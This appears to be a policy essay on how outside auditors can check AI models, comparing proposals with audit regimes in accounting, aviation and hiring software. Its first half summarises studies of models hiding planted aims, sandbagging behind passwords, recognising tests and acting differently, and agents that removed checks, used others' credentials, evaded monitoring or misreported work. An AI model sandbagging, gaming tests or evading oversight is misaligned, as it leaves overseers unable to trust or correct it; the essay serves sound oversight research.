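Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why, without being told about its aim or training. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into components that people can often label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

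The experiment is good evidence that a few days of expert work can expose a model's hidden aim. It is weaker evidence about how much access matters, because only one team worked without the weights and the data. Documents in the data also helped the winners by describing the planted biases outright. Real auditors might lack this advantage, since a fault that arose by accident would probably leave no such description.

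### Models that underperform on purpose

Regulators also want to know what a model can do, and a model might hide this by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, organised largely by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that the auditors lost.

A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and run probes on their internal activity. They classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train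 the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

Training was still the auditors' best method. Training on a single correct worked answer from the test restored a sandbagger's full ability. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That may not matter much to a regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after training shows what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before relying on their test scores. They also warn that one team and ten models, counting a practice round, are too few to establish a detection rate, and that full ability might be harder to restore in a model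 that sandbags because of its own goals.

### Automated auditors and the faults they miss

Human teams are expensive, and they can play each game only once because they then know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how, in 2025, Anthropic set AI agents to audit the model from the Marks experiment. A single agent identified the hidden aim in 13 per cent of runs, and pooling the findings of several agents raised that to 42 per cent.

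*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours and not to confess to it. They made four versions for each behaviour, training the model on either documents about the behaviour or example conversations, and then using either a weaker or a stronger method to discourage confession. An AI agent questions the model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

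With an ordinary chat connection, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised that to 58 per cent by having another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. Tools that read internal activity helped on the easiest models but slightly reduced success on those with the stronger training against confession. Success across all tools averaged 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models, which combined that training with example conversations.

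The agent reliably found faults that show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery and self-promotion. It did much worse on faults with a narrow trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees but treated everyone else normally, and an agent that could only chat with it rarely noticed. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the fault in 29 of 32 runs on two of the four versions.

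Sometimes the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that read the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. In another trial, agents that could read summaries of earlier automated tests questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. With the summaries, agents spotted a model that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but spotted one that withheld information to protect animals in 37, down from 60. A human auditor who starts from the company's own test results could easily make the same mistake.

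The agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, which inflates its success rates. Every model in the set also has a planted fault, so the test cannot measure how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, so a stronger auditor would probably do better.

Even with a success rate of 58 per cent, a clean audit result is hard to interpret. If 100 in every 1,000 models have a hidden fault and the audit never accuses a sound model, the auditor catches 58 faulty models and passes the other 42 along with 900 sound ones. So 4.5 per cent of the models that pass are faulty. At the 22.2 per cent success rate for the hardest group, about 8 per cent of the models that pass are faulty, compared with 10 per cent of all models before the audit. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its GPT-6 Astra system card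 in September 2026 that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Automated auditors have also struggled to detect sabotage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a study of 11 safety-research codebases that contained sabotage. The best AI auditor scored 0.77, and people with AI help scored slightly less, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.77 means that, given one sabotaged and one honest codebase, the auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about three times in four.

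### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

A law that gives auditors "access to the model" could mean several things.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That a fault exists, and some of the conditions that bring it out | Faults with rare triggers, and the reason for any fault |
| Reasoning text | Often, what the model was trying to do and whether it noticed a rule against it | Aims the model never writes down |
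| Weights | What the model can do after further training, and clues from its internal activity | Faults that the tools misread or miss |
| Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from, and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause | Causes spread thinly over millions of examples |

More access does not automatically produce a better audit. In AuditBench, the best tool used only the model's outputs and beat every tool that read its internals. But that tool made the model continue raw text with no chat format, which a public chatbot does not normally allow. An auditor limited to the public product would have been closer to the 35.5 per cent rate, so a law that gives auditors access should also specify the type of access.

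A developer can still learn from tests that examine only a model's outputs. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's leading public models, and Anthropic acknowledged that OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models. But the exercise used public models, and the Hugging Face break-in came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Auditors with access to a model's weights can use an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Researchers usually build the oracle from the same base model as the one under audit. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with two base models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. The oracle built from each model detected the other model's fixation more readily than its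 own. An oracle built from the developer's model may therefore inherit the fault it is supposed to find. Building it from an earlier version that auditors trust more might help, if one exists.

Training data is the hardest thing for auditors to get access to, and the most useful for finding causes. METR wanted to search it after the Hugging Face incident but could not. Without it, an auditor can report that a model cheats but has to accept the developer's explanation of why, and therefore also its assurance that the next model won't cheat.

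### When a model recognises the test

Auditors observe a model in tests and infer how it will behave in use. The inference is weaker if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because its behaviour in use could then be better or worse than the tests suggest.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in comparable situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae also reports that, depending on the model, the models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

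The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment to check the cause, telling the models that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them a right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases were only approximately matched with real ones, and six models are a small sample.

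Other results show models looking safer when they know they are being tested. *WARP*, a study of six models that operate web browsers, found that an explicit sign of an evaluation cut the success rate of hidden attacks by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in only 7 per cent when told it was in a benchmark. The cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

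An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to test scores, because some scores would need to be raised and others lowered. Last year's correction also won't work for this year's model. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

Models' ability to recognise tests affects how much weight to put on reassuring results from government testers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to take part in the research. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* reports that a more realistic AISI test also found no unprompted sabotage. In another part of that test,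 the testers placed each model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would continue. When they later asked the models about those transcripts, every model classified all of them as tests. This makes the results weaker evidence about what the models would do in a real laboratory, but they are still useful because sabotage even in an obvious test would be alarming.

The most direct way to check whether safety tests predict a model's behaviour in real use is to compare the test results with records of that use, as Hsu and Arnesen did with anonymised logs from OpenAI's coding tool. An outside auditor can repeat that comparison only if the developer has kept the logs and will share them. Such logs are therefore valuable even when nothing has gone wrong.

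### A written argument that outsiders can dispute

Developers have begun to combine test results, monitoring and other evidence in written risk reports. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage the company's work or help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument.

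Unlike a log, which shows what a model did, a risk report shows what the developer believed on a certain date and which evidence it relied on. This makes the belief easier to challenge later. For example, a company might argue that its model is safe partly because the model cannot plan without writing down its reasoning. If the next model can, anyone who kept the report can see which part of the argument has failed.

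METR's disagreement was useful for the same reason. A reviewer who accepts a conclusion but disputes some of the reasons for it shows where the next report needs better evidence, which tells the public more than a bare approval or rejection. Such a review is closer to an adequacy audit than to a compliance audit. Its weakness is that the developer usually chooses most of the evidence, and the reviewer may not be able to repeat the tests.

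According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand more about how the company monitors them. It adds that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect. These doubts affect much of the report's own evidence. A company can publish such a warning and still release the model, but a regulator could then ask for a comparison of test behaviour and real behaviour in the next report, and treat its absence as a gap.

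### Can AI judge safety work?

These reports need qualified reviewers to judge whether their arguments hold, and such people are scarce. If AI could do it, a regulator could review far more reports. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

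Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, compared with about 46 expected from guessing. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Most other models scored closer to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest in general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues warn that 92 pairs are too few to say much about which model judges best.

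The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Choosing between research plans also differs from checking a risk report, where a reviewer can look up the evidence for each claim. Still, both tasks depend on judging which risks matter and whether a method would reveal them, and these results don't justify leaving that judgement to a model. Searching a million transcripts for suspicious passages is a better use of AI, because a person can check the passages it finds.

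### Would auditors find a fault that nobody planted?

Auditors' success at finding planted faults may overstate how well they would find real ones. Researchers can plant only faults that they can imagine, and their auditors know there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a fault through a short burst of extra training changes a small part of the model, often in a way that tools can detect, whereas a fault that developed gradually in ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to detect.

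Whether accidental faults are easier or harder to find than planted ones probably depends on the fault. Marks's model, the sandbagging models and the AuditBench models were all trained to defeat an auditor. A model that develops a fault by accident may have had no such training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing.

Auditors have already found faults that nobody planted, which is the best reply to the objection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes auditor agents that search for misconduct by repeatedly changing a task and watching how a model responds. They found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and fabricated records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Outsiders have also found faults in real traffic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang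 (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

These discoveries show that the methods work outside staged games, but not how often they work, because nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. Studying past incidents could partly fill this gap. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers gave an automated auditor a general description of each of four kinds of misconduct from the Hugging Face incident, and it produced all four in a different model. One of the four took most of the computing power. Because that auditor knew what it was looking for, a fairer test would give an auditor a model from before an incident, tell it nothing, and count how many of the faults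 that later came to light it could find. An AI auditor trained before the incident would suit this test because, unlike human experts, it would not have read the news. The test is possible only if the developer has kept the old model and the records of what it did, which is a good reason for a record-keeping law to cover both.

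## How audit and certification work in other fields, and how the proposals compare

Lawmakers want outside auditors for AI, but those auditors have not yet settled on their methods. Other industries have had longer to work out who should check a company, how they should do it, and who should pay. The AI proposals are based mostly on four arrangements from those industries.

| Regime | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Against what standard |
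|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (United States) | The company pays its auditor; a levy on public companies and brokers pays for inspecting auditors | Financial statements, and often the controls behind them | Detailed accounting and auditing standards |
| Aircraft (United States) | The manufacturer pays the employees who approve much of the design on the FAA's behalf | Designs, tests and safety assessments | Federal airworthiness rules |
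| Management certificates (ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2) | The company | Procedures, and evidence that staff follow them | Published criteria, met with controls that the company largely chooses |
| Hiring software (New York City's Local Law 144) | The employer or the software's vendor | How often the software favours each sex and ethnic group | A set calculation with no pass mark |

### The inspectors who check the accountants

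The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it after scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

The board's inspectors choose a sample of finished audits, mostly risky ones, and check whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits that fell short:

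| Auditor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Small firms outside the global networks had an audit deficiency rate of 61 per cent in 2024, higher than the Big Four's, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66 per cent in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

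These numbers overstate the problem. The inspectors seek out difficult audits, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence may still have approved accurate accounts, as *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the industry's Center for Audit Quality, points out. Still, these failures occurred in a mature profession with detailed standards, and hardly anyone outside the firms would have known about them without the inspections. No equivalent body inspects the auditors of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create one, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

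The latest improvement may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that the Big Four's drop from 20 to 8 per cent had about a 1 in 14,000 probability of occurring by chance, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. EY, whose rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post suggests, as acknowledged speculation, that inspections became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The board also published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one the year before. The law keeps the firms' challenges to draft findings secret, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone removed findings before publication.

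A levy protects inspectors from the firms they inspect, but not from the government. Canadian Accountant reports that the levy fell by 18.4 per cent to $306 million after the cuts. An inspector of AI auditors would need some protection from both the auditors and the government.

### A compliant aircraft that crashed twice

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS, which could act on a single sensor's reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nuclear safety rules do not allow a reactor's protection system to depend on one sensor in this way.

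The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve designs on the agency's behalf. This is reasonable because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best and the agency cannot match industry salaries. But Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing came to certify 96 per cent of the MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of respondents felt undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

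The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had also failed to disclose changes to the software, according to HeraldNet's *Federal watchdog blasts FAA over certification of Boeing jet*, and later agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement to avoid prosecution for defrauding the agency.

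Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's Democratic staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The MAX would have passed a compliance audit, but complying with the rules was not enough to make it safe.

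The aircraft had a kind of monitor, an alert to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on much of the fleet, and Boeing knew this before the first crash. An inspector could have read about the alert in the design documents and missed the fault, which testing the alert in delivered aircraft would have revealed.

Delegation also caused problems after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that during recertification Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times to an MCAS failure. A developer that knows which tests an AI auditor will run could similarly influence the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to agree not to view, keep or train on an auditor's private tests.

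Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020. Changes to an approved product are a harder problem. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the inspector general found that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old models. The recommendation to fix this is still open. AI developers change their products far more often than Boeing does, so a law on certified AI models would have to specify how much a developer may alter a model before it needs a new certificate.

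### Certificates for good procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they correct mistakes. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. SOC 2 is an American report in which an accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other areas such as privacy or availability. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

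A Type 2 report could help check a monitor. If a developer listed its monitor among its controls, the accountant would look for evidence that the monitor had operated throughout the period. But the developer writes the description of its own system, and it could still get a clean report if it left the monitor out.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that frontier developers already hold ISO and SOC 2 security certifications. These support specific technical claims, such as that a company protects customers' data, but they don't show that an agent will stay inside its test environment. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks extended to how the companies were governed or whether they followed their safety frameworks.

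A breast implant scandal exposed the weakness of certifying procedures. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse, which was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits in advance and did not test the implants. Hundreds of thousands of women had received them by the time French authorities halted sales in 2010. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong.

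A company with poor procedures probably won't make a safe product except by luck, so these certificates have some value. They are least useful against a dishonest company with good paperwork.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

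The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and still comply, though other laws forbid discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own software does, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

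The city did not find out either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly here because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

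New York's audit was cheap and well defined, but the law failed to establish who had to have one. The state laws on frontier developers largely avoid this problem by using revenue and training compute to determine who is covered, since these are harder for a company to reinterpret. They may still share New York's other problem if a developer can carry on whatever the auditor reports.

### Three million trials without a failure

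Certifiers of aircraft parts and industrial controls often have to show that failures are extremely rare. An AI certifier might hope to do the same by running very many tests.

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

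(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than one time in 100. To claim less than one in a million, the tester needs three million clean trials. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

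IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. It grades equipment that rarely acts by its probability of failure on demand, and equipment that works continuously by its dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the loosest target at each level and the testing this method would require to demonstrate it.

| Level | Failures on demand | Clean trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
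|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Nobody can run a machine for 34,000 years, although a thousand identical machines could accumulate the same hours in 34 years. The standard therefore requires engineers to use stricter methods of design and verification at each higher level, in addition to testing. Evidence from design and verification is mostly missing for a trained model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

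Large numbers of trials are more practical for software because a developer can run many copies at once. With a thousand copies of a model and one minute per trial, three million trials take 50 hours. But the formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI.

A tester who writes 1,000 scenarios and has a computer reword each one 3,000 times can run three million trials. If the model handles all versions of a scenario alike, those trials are only about as informative as 1,000, and the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million.

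The count of clean trials also bounds the failure rate only for the version tested. Retraining, a new tool or different standing instructions can change that rate. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days. A certifier could repeat the tests after each change, but a model that kept learning in use would have no fixed failure rate to measure.

The problem is worse for AI models because, unlike valves, they face adversaries, who don't choose inputs at random. If one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, three million random trials will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it. A model that passed every trial may then fail close to 100 per cent of the time under attack.

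Finally, a model may behave differently with testers than with other users. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the non-profit lab Transluce in which models' behaviour changed depending on who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious. If the target is one failure in a million, even a small difference of this kind could make the test result meaningless.

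Tests can still support modest claims. If a monitor catches all 3,000 varied attacks in a test, a certifier can reasonably say that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of those kinds. The certifier would have to list the version and kinds of attack tested, and make no claim about attackers who adapt.

### Graded assurance for AI companies

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in time, access and cost, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

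| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could find | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, sustained concealment |
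| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their internals, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Unknown methods of evasion |

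They recommend the first level for all frontier developers, and the second level soon for the leading ones. METR's investigation of OpenAI does not fully match either level, because METR had some of the access required for the second but spent only days on site.

The level describes how much assurance the audit provides, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Companies will be tempted to advertise their level without the auditor's findings, and readers may assume that a "level 3" company is safer than one with a lower level.

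The best idea in the scheme may be that audit conclusions expire. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changed. This would address the MAX's problem of using old approvals for new designs. It would also make audits more expensive, and nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

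### Reviewing a company's promises

Compliance reviews of safety frameworks are less ambitious and could start sooner. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that might do them and found that none had all the necessary skills. The large accounting firms have reviewed compliance in many industries but know little about frontier AI. Specialists such as METR know the models but had no experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two, though each might blame the other for a mistake.

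The reviewer would first turn the framework into a list of specific controls and then check each one. Many promises are hard to convert into controls. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise it would keep whether or not it consulted anyone. They recommend stating the conditions that would trigger a consultation and having reviewers report which commitments were too vague to check. The second recommendation deserves wide adoption because it would expose vague commitments instead of rewarding companies for them.

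A review also needs consequences. The least demanding version lets the company proceed without delay after a bad result, while the most thorough requires it to postpone certain steps in development or release until it complies in key areas. In either case, employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a launch. Anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection would help with the fear of retaliation but not much with the profit motive.

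### Auditors on the payroll

Companies could also audit themselves. An internal audit department reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines, and public companies, banks and government bodies commonly have one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already expects signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk. Gomez and colleagues examine how a frontier developer might set up an internal audit department, and divide its work into three layers:

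- the model, including whether tests of its abilities are sound
- the systems around it, such as access controls, logs and monitors
- governance, including who can approve a release or override a safeguard

Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but their findings go out of date fastest. Governance audits stay current longer and cost less. The middle layer matters most for a law on monitors and records, because an audit at that layer would show whether a log captures the right events.

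Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor could see sensitive material that the company would not show to outsiders, and would be there all year. If engineers switched off a monitor for two weeks in February, an internal auditor might hear of it that month.

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries and careers, as Boeing's representatives did. Reporting to the board gives them some protection, unless the board is as eager to launch the product as the managers are. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. It is probably more useful for finding problems early and leaving records that an outside auditor can test.

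### Who should choose the auditor?

Outside auditors have reasons to avoid offending the companies they audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR had similar worries while writing its report on OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly keep each client below that share.

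Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he shares the worry that embedded auditors will become too friendly with the staff to criticise them. Rotating the auditors might help, but it would remove people who have just learned how the company works.

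Few people are available to rotate. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would quickly use up this supply. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and training academics to do some of the work.

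Several proposals would stop developers from paying their auditors directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present arrangement to the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues add insurers and an industry levy as possible sources of money, without choosing among them.

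A pool removes only part of the pressure if the developer still selects the auditor. The state could select the auditor too, and one large experiment suggests that this works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 polluting factories that were required by law to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

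This is the strongest evidence for state assignment, but the experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Its inspectors could also measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas AI has few such limits. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, stress the lack of technical consensus on what standards should put values such as trustworthiness into practice. If two honest auditors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, a second audit is less likely to expose a dishonest one.

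If the state assigned auditors, the results would also depend on the agency that chose them, and the doubts about the accounting inspectors show how a government might weaken such an agency. But a developer could no longer drop an auditor for an unwelcome finding. The system would come closest to the conditions in Gujarat if the agency assigned auditors to claims that someone can recheck, such as whether a monitor ran and what share of planted attacks it caught.

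### How far each duty reaches

An inspector might want to verify four claims about a monitor, and the main types of legal duty differ in how well they support those claims. Here, a company audit means a yearly check by an outsider, like the one Illinois will require, and product certification means approval of a particular model before release, modeled on aircraft certification.

| Duty | The monitor exists | It was running | It detects what it should | The system is safe |
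|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor mandate | Yes, if inspectors can check the version in use | No, without records | No, unless the law also requires tests of detection and false alarms | No |
| Log mandate | Partly, since alerts and version numbers point to one | Yes, if the log is complete and an outsider can detect changes to it | Partly, since auditors can search past conduct for cases it missed | No, though the log supplies evidence |
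| Company audit | Yes, if the company has promised one | Yes, for periods with reliable records | Only if the auditor may test it | A compliance audit cannot show this; an adequacy audit can offer a judgement |
| Product certification | Yes, in the approved version | Only during testing, unless inspections continue | Yes, within the limits of the tests | A judgement for one version and stated uses, which lapses when either changes |
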